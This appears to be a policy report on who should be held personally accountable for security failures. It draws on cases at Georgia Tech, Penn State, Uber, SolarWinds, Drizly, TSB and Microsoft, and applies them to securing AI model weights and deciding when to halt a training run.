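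The team had written and scored a model security plan, which described a laboratory that used all of the university's standard protections. The head of the team later called it a "fictitious environment". The CISO at the time testified that practically every real laboratory's plan departed from the model.

The Astrolavos Lab couldn't have earned a 98. The three main antivirus requirements were worth five, five and three points, so a laboratory that failed them and met every other requirement would have scored:

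110 − 5 − 5 − 3 = 97

The compliance team said it acted on instructions from the office that manages research contracts. GTRC's general manager, who also ran the contracts office on an interim basis, testified that she had warned colleagues that the score would mislead the government. The U.S. Department of Justice did not identify who went ahead despite her warning.

In July 2022 an assistant to a vice president at GTRC signed a certificate of compliance for the second contract. The department did not allege that this person had any say over the laboratory's computers.

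### The settlement and Georgia Tech's defence

In September 2025 GTRC agreed to pay $875,000, about 4.5 percent of the roughly $19.5 million in invoices that the government challenged. Half of the $875,000 is restitution. Craig and Koza receive $201,250 of the payment under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* with GTRC. GTRC "strictly denies" the allegations, and the department acknowledged in *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000* that nobody had determined liability.

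Georgia Tech's main legal defence was that these requirements didn't apply because it did "fundamental research", which is broadly work that researchers are free to publish. The parties settled before the court ruled on that argument, according to Arnold & Porter's *School's Back in Session* (2025). The university said in a statement quoted by MeriTalk that the government had told it the research "did not require cybersecurity restrictions". It also said that no information had leaked (Holland & Knight, 2024), and the department never alleged that any had.

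The defence looks weak for at least part of the second contract. That contract originally covered only fundamental research, but the laboratory asked for access to restricted information, and the parties amended the contract in November 2022 to add it. The government also quoted messages in which the laboratory's staff discussed how much controlled information they had on their servers.

The evidence on the antivirus software and the score is fairly strong because much of it comes from emails and sworn testimony by the people involved. The department's explanation of their motives is less certain. Former employees said leaders treated researchers who won large contracts like "star quarterbacks" and let them ignore the rules. The department chose those quotations to support its case, and no court tested them.

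The settlement doesn't make anyone at Georgia Tech responsible for preventing a repeat. Report on Research Compliance's *GA Tech 'Worked Hard to Educate' DOJ* (2025) points out that the government required no corrective action. The government kept the right to pursue individuals, but the Georgia Tech Research Corporation pays the settlement.

### Penn State

Pennsylvania State University settled a similar case for $1.25 million in October 2024. The case involved 15 military and NASA contracts or subcontracts between 2018 and 2023. Penn State had submitted scores showing that it didn't meet some requirements. The government alleged in *The Pennsylvania State University Agrees to Pay $1.25M* that the university misstated when it would meet them and didn't follow through on its plans to do so.

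Decker also alleged that an interim CISO had told staff to fill gaps in the government's database with template documents, and that all 20 records the university submitted were false. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* with Penn State does not include the claim about templates, so that claim deserves more caution than the one about dates.

Decker says he told the university's head of research in June 2022 that Penn State had never complied. He says that she told him not to discuss his findings with the interim provost, that she later asked whether anyone had frozen work on the affected contracts, and that nobody did.

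Penn State admitted no wrongdoing. In Rushton's *Penn State to Pay $1.25M to Settle Claims It Failed to Comply*, the university says its sponsors had not suggested that anyone had compromised the information, and that the government's concerns were mainly about documentation. That may be true, but the government relied mainly on those documents to know whether the protections existed.

| | Georgia Tech | Penn State, by Decker's account |
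|---|---|---|
| Who signed or submitted the claims? | Compliance staff submitted the score; an assistant to a vice president at GTRC signed a later certificate | Staff in the information security office |
| Who knew about the problem? | The laboratory's director, its head of IT and the compliance team; GTRC's general manager by December 2021 | Some security staff; the head of research from June 2022 |
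| Who could have compelled a fix? | GTRC's general manager or the vice president for research, by stopping the money | The head of research or the provost, by stopping the work |
| What did they do? | The general manager had billing suspended in December 2021 | Nobody stopped the work |

The people who submitted the claims had little control over the laboratories. Only those who controlled the money or the work could have forced a repair. The same problem could arise under the Pentagon's newer certification programme if a university chooses an Affirming Official who can't suspend a project.

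More universities may face such cases, since two with such similar problems are unlikely to be the only ones. Julie Bracker, the lawyer for the whistleblowers at both universities, told Report on Research Compliance in 2025 that her firm had more than a dozen cybersecurity cases under seal, though she has a commercial interest in saying so.

### Rules that name someone

Universities must already name a responsible person for some kinds of data. The Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule, which protects consumers' financial information, applies to universities that handle federal student aid. Each must appoint a Qualified Individual to oversee, implement and enforce its security programme. This person must report to the governing board in writing at least once a year. Certain exceptions, such as an alternative to multifactor login, need this person's written approval.

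The university can hire an outside firm as its Qualified Individual, but it stays responsible and must appoint a senior employee to supervise the firm. The rule doesn't require the Qualified Individual to have authority over research, so a university could have someone who answers to the board for the security of student loan records but nobody who does so for a valuable model.

A 2021 presidential memorandum requires institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science funding to certify that they have a research security programme that includes cybersecurity. White House guidance from 2022 calls for a named point of contact. This person, like the contacts that New York requires of AI developers, may have no authority to disconnect a cluster.

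Contract terms are the most likely to cover weights. The Pentagon's rules for controlled technical information apply to material with a military or space use that is subject to limits on access or release. The examples include data sets, source code and executable software, but not weights. Weights that a university produces for a restricted military project would probably still qualify. A more basic clause applies to federal contractors generally and protects non-public information that the government provides or that they generate for it.

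| Rule | Who must the university name? | Which data does it cover? | Does it cover weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards Rule | Qualified Individual | Customers' financial information, such as student loan records | Generally not |
| Federal research-security policy | Point of contact | Research programmes at institutions with more than $50 million in federal science funding | Only through general security measures |
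| Pentagon terms for controlled information | Affirming Official, where the certification programme applies | Restricted technical information, including software and data sets | Probably, if the contract restricts them |
| Basic federal contract clause | Nobody | Non-public information provided by or generated for the government | Probably, if made for the government and not meant for release |

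A university that trains a model with its own money, or borrows unreleased weights from a developer for a private project, may fall outside all of these rules. If none of them apply to borrowed weights, the developer's contract has to name the responsible person and set the security requirements.

A model's status can also change during a project. Weights that researchers planned to publish may become restricted once they train the model further on controlled military data. Someone has to recognize this before the data arrives, and the office that negotiates the contract will usually know first.

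### The researchers' objection

Researchers object, with some justification, that central control slows their work and that central IT doesn't understand specialised systems. For example, a laboratory that studies malicious software can lose its samples if an antivirus program deletes them. A rule written for office laptops can also disable an expensive instrument whose software runs only on an old operating system.

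Researchers at Georgia Tech had some reason to doubt its compliance team. Craig and Koza complain that the team's assessors lacked training and once counted a disk encryption program as protection against malicious software, which it isn't. But poor central expertise is also a reason to hire better assessors. The Astrolavos Lab's own head of IT testified that only the director's opposition kept the lab from running antivirus software, so specialised equipment can't explain why the lab went without it.

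A university can build a secure enclave, a separate set of computers and accounts for sensitive work, instead of imposing the same rules on every laboratory. One named owner is in charge of the enclave, and most researchers carry on as before. Contracts require researchers with restricted data or unreleased weights to join, while others may choose to because it saves them from writing a security plan or managing their own servers.

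Penn State's Applied Research Laboratory is a useful example, although it is a whole laboratory, much larger than a typical enclave. It was physically separate from the rest of the university, ran its systems separately, and had its own chief information officer. Decker, who held that job, says he took about two years to meet the military's requirements, and that sponsors and inspectors were satisfied afterwards. He is praising his own work, but his account makes sense because he was responsible for a system he could change.

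A system can be called a secure enclave without being secure. Decker also alleges that Penn State set up "secure enclaves" for other researchers inside a commercial Microsoft service that wasn't approved for controlled information. Enclaves need managed laptops too, because an intruder who controls a researcher's own laptop can watch the screen as the researcher works with protected files. Georgia Tech's compliance employee saw this risk in leaving laptops out of the Astrolavos plan.

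For AI work, the enclave must also have enough computing power. If its chips are much slower than those in the professor's laboratory, researchers will look for reasons to move the weights out. The enclave's owner therefore needs a budget and someone who understands training systems. The owner should also be able to approve a different protection where a standard one would break an experiment.

The owner also needs some control over project funds. The contracts office could refuse to open a project's account until the owner confirms that the sensitive data will stay in the enclave, and freeze the account if the researchers move the data elsewhere. The owner would also submit the security score, so that it describes a real system.

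On a shared cluster, the host institution should appoint the owner, and each partner should name a sponsor for every account it requests. Unless the sponsor renews it, the account would close on the date the researcher's contract ends. The host would no longer have to wait for another university to report that a student has left.

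## Does holding individuals to account improve security?

A university or an AI developer can quickly name an owner for a computing cluster, but whether security improves depends on what the owner does next. The case for personal penalties rests on the prediction that executives who could lose money, their job or their freedom will find out about problems, spend time and money fixing them, and not hide them.

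These predictions can conflict. An executive who looks harder for flaws finds more of them, and a prosecutor may later use each one as evidence that the executive knew about it. The effect of a penalty therefore depends heavily on what it punishes. Authorities have pursued some executives for allegedly deceiving people about security and others for managing their systems badly.

### Penalties for deception

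Joe Sullivan became Uber's chief security officer in 2015 and also its deputy general counsel a year later. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, was investigating a 2014 breach at the company, and Sullivan testified about how Uber protected its data. In October 2016 hackers copied more data, including the names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people. They used login keys found in Uber's code, much as the 2014 hacker had.

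According to the appeals court opinion, *USA v. Sullivan* (McKeown, 2025), Sullivan and a group of staff then pressed the hackers to sign a non-disclosure agreement that presented the theft as research under Uber's bug bounty programme, and Uber paid them $100,000. Sullivan told the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, that the hackers had signed, but didn't tell the general counsel. He also approved statements to the FTC that the data was encrypted, though some of it wasn't. When Dara Khosrowshahi took over as chief executive in 2017, Sullivan told him that the hackers had downloaded nothing. Khosrowshahi discovered the truth, fired him and made the breach public.

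A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony. He received three years' probation, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear his case, according to its *Order List* (2026) for 29 June. The convictions were for what he did after the breach, not for leaving the company open to the same kind of attack twice.

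Sullivan argued that he had no personal duty to tell the FTC anything. The appeals court didn't have to settle that, because Uber had a duty to, and a person can be guilty of causing a company to break its duty. A security chief at an AI developer could face a similar charge for hiding a theft of weights from a federal agency that was already investigating the company.

The SolarWinds case also concerned what a company told outsiders, but ended without a verdict. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, sued the software company and its CISO, Timothy Brown, alleging that they had defrauded investors by concealing security problems. It was the SEC's first formal action against a CISO, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

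According to Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025), a judge threw out most of the SEC's claims against SolarWinds and its CISO, Timothy Brown, in July 2024 but allowed a narrow fraud claim about certain security disclosures. In November 2025 the SEC dropped what was left and gave up the right to bring it again. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) describes this as an exercise of the agency's discretion that doesn't necessarily reflect its position on other cases. Brown had been a defendant for two years, and CISOs still don't know when they might be liable for their company's public statements.

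### Penalties for weak security

Drizly, an online marketplace for alcohol, had no senior executive in charge of security when an intruder stole data on 2.5 million customers in July 2020. Its chief executive, James Cory Rellas, had hired senior people for finance, legal affairs, marketing and several other departments. The FTC's *In the Matter of Drizly, LLC* alleges that the company required employees to reach its code through their personal GitHub accounts. One executive received access for a one-day programming event in 2018 and still had it two years later. His password was short and he had used it elsewhere, so the intruder got in through his account.

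The FTC accused Drizly and Rellas of inadequate security and of misleading customers about it. They settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC did not fine Rellas. The January 2023 order applies to him for ten years at any business that holds data on at least 25,000 consumers, if he owns most of it, runs it or is a senior officer responsible for its security. He must make sure the business has a security programme, a qualified person in charge of it and vulnerability tests every four months.

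The British bank TSB had an executive who was clearly responsible for its move to a new computer system in April 2018, which disrupted online banking, telephone banking and all 550 branches. Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer, was in charge of the project and of TSB's dealings with SABIS, the sister company that built the system. The bank's risk register also listed him as the owner of the risk that the move would disrupt services.

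About two weeks before the move, SABIS wrote that it was confident the system would be ready. Some tests were unfinished, and the assurances from SABIS's own suppliers came with caveats. Abarca stated in an attestation that TSB could rely on the letter, but he hadn't checked whether SABIS had examined the suppliers' assurances critically. The board's papers didn't include the letter.

The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, fined Abarca £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to supervise the supplier (*Final Notice*, 2023). The fine would have been £116,600 if he had not settled early. The authority acted under the UK's Senior Managers Regime, which makes named managers at banks answerable for the areas they run. It did not accuse him of hiding anything, and no hacker was involved, but an AI executive could easily make the same mistake with a data centre or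 an outside evaluator.

| Person | What they controlled | Accusation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Sullivan, Uber | Security; also a senior legal role | Obstructing an investigation and concealing a felony | Conviction, three years' probation |
| Timothy Brown, SolarWinds | Security programme | Misleading investors about security | Judge dismissed most claims; SEC dropped the rest |
| James Cory Rellas, Drizly | The whole company | Weak security and misleading customers | Ten years of security duties, no fine |
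| Carlos Abarca, TSB | IT, the move to the new system and the main supplier | Poor supervision of the supplier | £81,620 fine |

### Do executives look for problems?

Penalizing executives who know about a flaw and don't fix it gives them a reason not to look for flaws. The FTC can partly avoid this problem. To get an order against a chief executive, it need only show that the person took part in the practices or had authority to control them, as Wilson (2022) explains in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson*. Rellas therefore couldn't have escaped the order by proving that he knew nothing about passwords. But to make an individual pay money, the FTC has to show knowledge, reckless indifference or deliberate avoidance of the truth.

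The British standard of "reasonable steps" also makes ignorance a poor defence, because those steps include checking whether a supplier is ready. Under either approach, an AI executive who never asked where the copies of the weights were would be at least as likely to be penalised as one who asked and acted on the answer.

The SolarWinds case may have had the opposite effect. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that industry leaders feared the SEC would use honest internal assessments as evidence and so discourage CISOs from writing down weaknesses. These leaders had an interest in the outcome, but their prediction is plausible. A CISO could avoid creating evidence for a regulator by reporting flaws by telephone, but their successor would then have no record of them.

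A regulator can also require executives to look for security flaws, as the FTC did with Rellas. But a test every four months is now too infrequent because new flaws appear so quickly.

### Do they spend money on repairs?

A penalty can change spending only if the person who faces it controls the budget or the work. Rellas could have hired a security executive, and Abarca had already played a key part in postponing TSB's move once. The CISO in the storage server example had no such power, so threatening them with a fine wouldn't get the server patched.

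Even an executive with full authority may find the threat too remote. Suppose a head of research would lose a $20,000 bonus by stopping a training run for two days. If there is a 2 percent chance that someone steals the weights through the flaw, discovers the theft and traces it to this decision, the penalty would have to exceed $1 million to outweigh the bonus:

$20,000 ÷ 0.02 = $1,000,000

Abarca paid the equivalent of about $100,000, five years after the failure. At the same odds, a fine of that size has an expected cost of only $2,000. Damage to the executive's reputation would add to this, but it also depends on discovery.

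Inspecting security before any theft makes a penalty more likely. If an inspector has a 50 percent chance of finding a serious flaw that nobody has fixed or formally accepted, a $50,000 penalty for it has an expected cost of $25,000, which is more than the bonus. The company could impose this penalty itself by cutting the executive's pay. People don't calculate this precisely, but a small penalty they expect will probably influence them more than a huge one they think is unlikely.

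Wilson objected that personal orders might push executives to spend on the wrong things. She argued that a chief executive has hundreds of issues to deal with, and that companies know better than regulators which ones need that person's attention. Khan (2022) replied in *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan* that running a big company is no excuse for putting other priorities ahead of legal duties. Wilson's argument is stronger when a company bears most of the harm from its own mistakes. Much of the harm from stolen weights could fall on outsiders, so a developer left to set its own priorities would probably spend too little on security.

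### Do they admit what went wrong?

Raising the penalty for weak security can make concealment more attractive. Suppose an executive who admits a theft would lose W because their poor security allowed it. An executive who hides the theft loses nothing unless it comes to light, which has probability q. In that case, they lose W plus an extra penalty for concealment, C. Hiding costs more on average only if:

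q × (W + C) > W

If W is $500,000 and there is a 20 percent chance of exposure, C has to be more than $2 million. If W doubles to $1 million, C has to be more than $4 million. A regulator that fined executives more heavily for weak security, and changed nothing else, would give them a stronger reason to keep quiet.

The company or regulator can fix this by reducing the penalty for executives who admit a theft promptly. If an executive who comes forward loses $100,000 and one who gets caught loses $500,000, a 20 percent chance of being caught means that hiding the theft also costs $100,000 on average. Any extra penalty for concealment then makes admission cheaper. The chance of being caught may be lower than 20 percent for thefts by states, most of which never become public according to RAND, so the discount for admission would need to be even larger.

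Sullivan's conviction makes the threat of prosecution for covering up a breach more credible. He avoided prison, but his case lasted nearly six years, from the charges to the Supreme Court's refusal to hear it. Other executives now know that paying hackers and describing their theft as research won't make it legal. The deterrent is weaker if there is no investigation to obstruct and no duty to report. In California and New York, a developer generally doesn't have to report a theft of weights until someone gets hurt.

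Leniency should cover honest mistakes and prompt reports, but not lies. An executive who reports that an unpatched server has leaked a checkpoint should still have to explain why it was unpatched. A regulator could take the report into account when setting the penalty, much as the Prudential Regulation Authority reduced Abarca's penalty by 30 percent for settling early.

### Microsoft after the 2023 intrusion

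Microsoft is the closest case to a frontier AI developer, because it is a large technology company that had to change how it ran security after a government investigation. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. They used a Microsoft signing key from 2016 to forge the digital passes that prove a user has signed in. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but delayed because of technical difficulties.

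The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) calls the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. The board, a US government body that included outside experts, interviewed 20 organisations and individuals and compared Microsoft with other cloud companies, some of which had protections that Microsoft lacked. It also criticised Microsoft for letting an employee's laptop from a newly acquired company join the corporate network in 2021 without noticing that hackers had compromised it. Microsoft didn't know how the hackers got the signing key used in the 2023 intrusion, so it is unclear whether the laptop played a part.

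The review also found that Microsoft was slow to correct a public mistake. The company published a probable cause in September 2023 and told the board in November that the account was inaccurate, but it didn't correct the public version until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about its plans. No executive faced a criminal charge or a personal fine in the review. Removing personal penalties therefore wouldn't guarantee openness, because companies can be reluctant to correct the record even without them.

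The board wanted Microsoft's chief executive and directors to focus on security themselves and publish a plan with dates. It said the chief executive should hold senior officers accountable for carrying out the plan, and that leaders should consider pausing new features until security had improved substantially. These recommendations put the responsibility on people who could reassign engineers and delay products, which a recommendation to hire a better CISO would not have done.

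Microsoft has since appointed deputy CISOs for its main security functions and every engineering division. They sit on a new governance council and report directly to the CISO, Igor Tsyganskiy, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*. In BusinessWorld's *A commitment to a safer future for the Philippines*, Microsoft says it has dedicated the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to this security overhaul, the Secure Future Initiative (SFI). The deputies should keep the CISO better informed, for example about forgotten servers, but it is less clear whether they can make a division stop work.

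Microsoft's latest figures look good. *Securing our future* (2026), published in July, reports that phishing-resistant multifactor login protects 99.97 percent of user-device combinations. The company has also removed 1.4 million unused applications and fixed more than 550,000 serious vulnerabilities in open-source software. Microsoft credits its deputy CISOs and a central risk register with improving accountability.

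Progress on the programme's objectives looks slower. In April 2025, five of 28 objectives were nearly complete and 11 had made significant progress, according to company figures reported in Cyber Security News' *Microsoft’s Secure Future Initiative*. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives at their target, three nearly complete and 12 with significant progress. The total across these categories therefore rose from 16 to 18 in about 15 months. If there are still 28 objectives, ten have yet to make significant progress. Microsoft says the work evolves as risks change, so some targets may have become harder.

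Microsoft reports these figures itself and chooses which to publish. A count of 550,000 repairs means little without the number of flaws still open, and the missing 0.03 percent could include administrators with access to everything. The figures also describe protections rather than intrusions. Executives would have a reason to choose objectives they could easily meet if their bonuses depended on such measures.

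It is hard to tell how much accountability contributed to any improvement, because Microsoft received a humiliating public review, reorganised its security leadership and assigned a huge number of engineers to security at about the same time. The engineers might have achieved much of the improvement without the deputy CISOs. But somebody had to take those engineers off other work, and the board had asked Microsoft's leaders to make that decision.

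### Why breach counts can mislead

Comparing many companies could in principle separate the effect of accountability from other factors. A researcher might compare breaches at companies whose CISO is a senior executive with breaches at companies whose CISO is more junior, adjusting for size and industry. The same method could test whether companies have fewer breaches when their directors have security expertise or when executives' pay is linked to security. But researchers can count only the breaches that companies find and disclose.

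Suppose a senior CISO halves the number of breaches but also makes a company much better at noticing them.

| | Actual breaches | Share found and reported | Reported breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 companies with a senior CISO | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| 100 companies without one | 20 | 30% | 6 |

The companies with a senior CISO report a third more breaches, even though they suffer half as many. A researcher who counted only reported breaches would conclude that senior CISOs make security worse.

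Detection does vary this much in practice. The State Department discovered the Microsoft intrusion because it had paid for more detailed logs and written its own rule for spotting unusual access to email. Customers without those logs were less likely to notice. Drizly learned of its breach from media reports that its customers' accounts were for sale. If the thief had kept the data private, Drizly might have appeared in the statistics as a company with no breach that year.

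Executives who lose part of their bonus for every reported breach have a reason to report fewer, so a pay scheme could appear to work even if it only discouraged people from looking for breaches. Directors with security expertise may increase the number of reported breaches by asking questions that uncover old intrusions.

A company that expects attacks also has more reason to hire a senior security chief, so a simple comparison of companies may link good security chiefs with security problems they didn't cause. Uber, for example, hired Sullivan after its 2014 breach, when his reputation was "world-class" according to McKeown.

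Researchers can reduce these problems by following the same companies before and after a change in leadership, and by using measures that don't depend on what a company reports. For example, outsiders can scan a company's public systems and record how long it takes to patch known flaws. But they can't scan training clusters, so this method would provide little evidence about how secure those are. There are also too few frontier developers and known thefts of weights for a statistical comparison. Researchers can learn from individual cases how incentives work or fail, but not how many breaches personal accountability prevents.

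### Scapegoats

Uber's treatment of Sullivan raises the concern that a company could sacrifice one executive to protect itself. Infosecurity Magazine's *Uber Settles 2016 Hacking Case With DoJ* reports that Uber avoided prosecution over the breach by agreeing to provide material and witnesses for the case against him. Sullivan hadn't acted alone, and Kalanick knew that the hackers had signed a contract.

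However, prosecutors often need a company's help to prove what one person did, and the jury convicted Sullivan for his own conduct. Uber also paid $148 million to settle with the states. The concern is more serious for a CISO who has deceived nobody but takes the blame for a flaw that someone else refused to let them fix.

Penalising the company as well makes it harder for the company to escape responsibility by blaming one executive. British regulators had already fined TSB £48.65 million, about 600 times Abarca's penalty, according to Scottish Financial News' *Former TSB CIO fined £81,620 for mismanagement of IT migration*. Inside an AI developer, a signed risk acceptance also offers some protection against misplaced blame. If the head of research had signed to accept the risk of keeping the storage server running, the company would struggle to blame the CISO for the theft that followed.

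### Defensive paperwork

Executives who fear penalties may collect documents that protect them instead of fixing systems. Such documents can be worth little. In its letter to TSB, the supplier SABIS described what it hoped would happen, and Abarca passed that confidence on in his attestation to the people deciding whether to go ahead.

The regulator didn't accept the paperwork as a defence. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* notes that the regulator specifically criticised how Abarca had assured the board. Similarly, under Drizly's order, the outside assessors who check the company every two years may not rely primarily on its managers' word. They must identify the evidence they examined, including any tests they carried out, and explain why it was enough.

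Some paperwork is still worth having, such as a signed risk acceptance, which takes a few minutes to write and can change the decision. A 40-page statement that the company takes security seriously takes much longer to write and probably won't change it.

### Recruitment

Good candidates may refuse a job that could bring a lawsuit or a criminal charge. Those who accept may worry least about risk, which is a poor quality in a security chief. They may also want higher pay, legal cover and insurance, which a frontier developer can afford more easily than a university.

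The threat to individual executives is real but easy to exaggerate. British regulators had 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022, according to figures Macfarlanes cites, but these covered financial firms generally. Scottish Financial News called the fine on Abarca unusual. Sullivan's dismissal didn't end his career; he was chief security officer at the internet company Cloudflare when he went on leave to prepare for his trial.

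A developer can reassure honest candidates by promising to pay their legal costs unless a court finds that they lied or deliberately hid a breach. It should also give them enough power to do the job. Wilson pointed out that the FTC's order makes no allowance for a future board or boss who prevents Rellas from meeting his obligations. A candidate who would be accountable for the security of model weights should ask for stop authority in writing, and should probably turn down the job if the developer refuses.

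## Which executive should own the decision?

Written stop authority lets a CISO halt a training run, but the developer must still decide who may keep a run going despite a known flaw. Five executives have some claim to that decision: the chief executive, the CISO, the head of infrastructure or engineering, the head of research, and a chief risk or safety officer. They would probably disagree about the unpatched storage server because they would weigh different consequences.

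### What the server might cost

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that halting the training run for 48 hours to install the patch costs $4 million, and that leaving the flaw open for a month carries a 0.5 percent chance that someone steals the weights. If a theft would cost the company $500 million, the expected cost of waiting is:

0.005 × $500 million = $2.5 million

That is less than $4 million, so a company that counts only its own losses will wait. But whoever steals the model may use it against other people. If the total loss, including harm to others, is $5 billion, the expected cost of waiting is much higher:

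0.005 × $5 billion = $25 million

Based on that figure, the company should patch the server immediately. If the loss were below $800 million, the expected cost of waiting would be lower than the cost of the halt.

| Who decides | Cost of halting, as they see it | Expected cost of waiting, as they see it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A head of research whose bonus depends only on the schedule | $4 million | Nothing | Wait |
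| A chief executive who counts only the company's losses | $4 million | $2.5 million | Wait |
| A CISO who answers only for breaches | Nothing | $2.5 million | Patch |
| A chief risk officer with instructions to count harm to others | $4 million | $25 million | Patch |

The CISO in the table makes the right decision, but only by ignoring the cost of halting the run. By the same reasoning, they would also halt it over a flaw with a one in a million chance of leading to theft, which has an expected cost of only $5,000 even at the higher loss. The chief executive would patch the server if the board told them to count harm to others. So the company has to decide which losses count, as well as which executive owns the decision.

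The 0.5 percent chance of theft is the least reliable number in the example. If a theft would cause a loss of $5 billion, halting is worthwhile when the chance of theft is above 0.08 percent. If the loss would be $500 million, the chance has to be above 0.8 percent. Nobody can measure such small probabilities well, and an executive who wants to keep going can usually find an estimate to justify it. The CISO should therefore estimate the chance of theft, and the head of research should estimate the cost of the halt, both in writing, before anyone decides.

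They could also wait until a hardware failure stops the run and install the patch then. If the risk is spread evenly over 30 days, each day of waiting has an expected cost of about $830,000 at the higher loss. Waiting is then worthwhile only if the run is likely to stop within about five days. Making this judgment takes knowledge from both the security team and the research team.

### The chief executive

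Only the chief executive controls the whole budget and every department's schedule, which matters because big security repairs need people from outside the security team. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that when Anthropic delayed its next model in November, it was moving more than 100 employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved.

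A chief executive can't know enough about individual security flaws. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Spending five minutes reading about each one would take 1,500 hours, or nearly nine months of full-time work.

A chief executive also has a strong interest in growth, especially once the company has public shareholders. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes pressure on the company to maintain its safety values while managing Wall Street's expectations. The shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Anthropic announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise suggests that investors didn't mind the delay, but the evidence isn't strong because index funds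 had to buy the stock at that day's close, as the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out.

The chief executive's limited knowledge is an easier problem to solve than their conflict of interest. Out of 18,000 flaws, a chief executive needs to see only the few serious ones near the weights that somebody wants to leave open past the deadline. They can delegate the rest in writing, as managers at electricity utilities do. The board must handle the conflict of interest, since nobody else in the company can overrule the chief executive.

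### The CISO

Many companies already treat the CISO as the owner, at least after something has gone wrong. Fastly's *The AI Speed Tax* (2026) reports a survey of 2,000 IT decision makers at large organisations, which the research agency Sapio ran online in late 2025. It found that 73 percent of organisations hold the CISO ultimately responsible for a breach. Yet only 43 percent of respondents thought it was clear who was responsible for incidents, and another 43 percent thought it wasn't. If everyone answered both questions, at least 16 percent said both that the CISO was ultimately responsible and that responsibility was unclear.

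The mismatch was greater at companies that call themselves "AI-first". There, 79 percent hold the CISO responsible, compared with 57 percent elsewhere, and 51 percent reported confusion about who handles incidents, compared with 23 percent.

Fastly, the source of these figures, sells security services to the kind of company it describes as unprepared. The survey's "AI-first" companies use AI in their core business, but probably few of them train frontier models. The question about clarity was about who deals with an incident, not who decides beforehand whether to leave a flaw open, so the survey is better evidence of who gets blamed than of who has the authority to decide.

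A CISO knows more about attackers than the other candidates do and isn't responsible for releasing models. But according to Infosecurity Magazine, Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, argued at a conference in October that CISOs rarely own the business risk of deploying technology such as AI. He said their job is to interpret that risk and make sure the company's leaders understand who owns it. An opinion piece in the same magazine says a board should ask whether the company gave its CISO the means to deal with a risk, and who accepted the risk if the company delayed.

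Weatherford's view is persuasive about accepting a risk, but less so about stopping a run. Halting the run by mistake costs $4 million and everyone notices immediately, whereas mistakenly accepting the risk could cost billions and can't be undone. A company can therefore give stop authority to someone who may use it slightly too often, while leaving the power to accept serious risks with someone who is also responsible for the schedule.

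To discourage needless halts, the company could allow the CISO, say, ten days of halts a year. At $2 million a day, that would cost at most $20 million, and the CISO would save the days for serious flaws. Halts beyond the allowance would need the chief executive's approval.

The CISO also has a conflict of interest. A serious flaw that has been open for months may reflect badly on the security programme, which gives the CISO a reason to play it down. Many CISOs are also overstretched. In a 2026 survey by IANS Research and Artico Search, 52 percent said their responsibilities were not manageable with the resources they had, according to TechTarget.

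### The head of infrastructure or engineering

The storage engineers work for the head of infrastructure, who can tell them to install the patch and may know how to do it in less than 48 hours. This executive can also prevent flaws by choosing safer designs. Marshall Erwin, Fastly's CISO, says that if people come to him for approval, he has probably already failed, because security has to influence a system before anyone builds it. That is a good reason to make engineers responsible for security from the start.

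However, the head of infrastructure would be judging their own department's maintenance. They also usually have to keep the machines running, so a halt counts against them too. Their control of the server doesn't extend to the research schedule that depends on it.

These objections are good reasons not to let the head of infrastructure accept serious risks to the weights. That executive can still be accountable for keeping the inventory complete and finishing repairs on time, if someone else checks the repairs and grants any extensions.

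### The head of research

The head of research is a reasonable choice to own the decision, despite having the most to gain from waiting, because they can already stop the run. That authority is partly why the European code of practice suggests that executives like this one should own the risk. They also know best what would be lost in a halt, and they can reduce those losses. A research team that expected to stop for patches could save checkpoints more often and plan its experiments around the interruptions.

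The head of research has a severe conflict of interest, though, and usually has limited knowledge of attackers. The company could reduce the conflict by charging the expected cost of each open flaw to the research budget. In the storage server example, the charge would be about $830,000 a day, so waiting five days would cost the department more than the halt. The head of research would then have an incentive to argue that the chance of theft was lower, so someone outside the department would have to set the charge.

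With that protection, the head of research could reasonably own minor risks for short periods. For a serious flaw, sign-off from someone with no stake in the schedule is a better safeguard than any bonus formula.

### The chief risk or safety officer

A chief risk or safety officer has the least to gain from a fast release or a security programme that looks good, so is well placed to insist that the company count harm to outsiders. The role can have real power. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, for example, approves relevant development decisions.

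However, most such officers have little direct contact with the machines and few engineers of their own. They may understand what a model could do but know little about how someone might steal it. Adding another approver can also make everyone else less careful.

A narrow role would avoid much of this. The officer could set the loss figure that everyone else uses and challenge any proposal to leave a serious flaw open. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that the challenge must come before the decision, from someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on approval. It also calls for a record of who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided, whether anyone could still reverse the decision, and what happened afterwards. A junior engineer's name would stay confidential so that objecting didn't harm their career.

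| Executive | Authority over budget and schedule | Knowledge | Conflict of interest |
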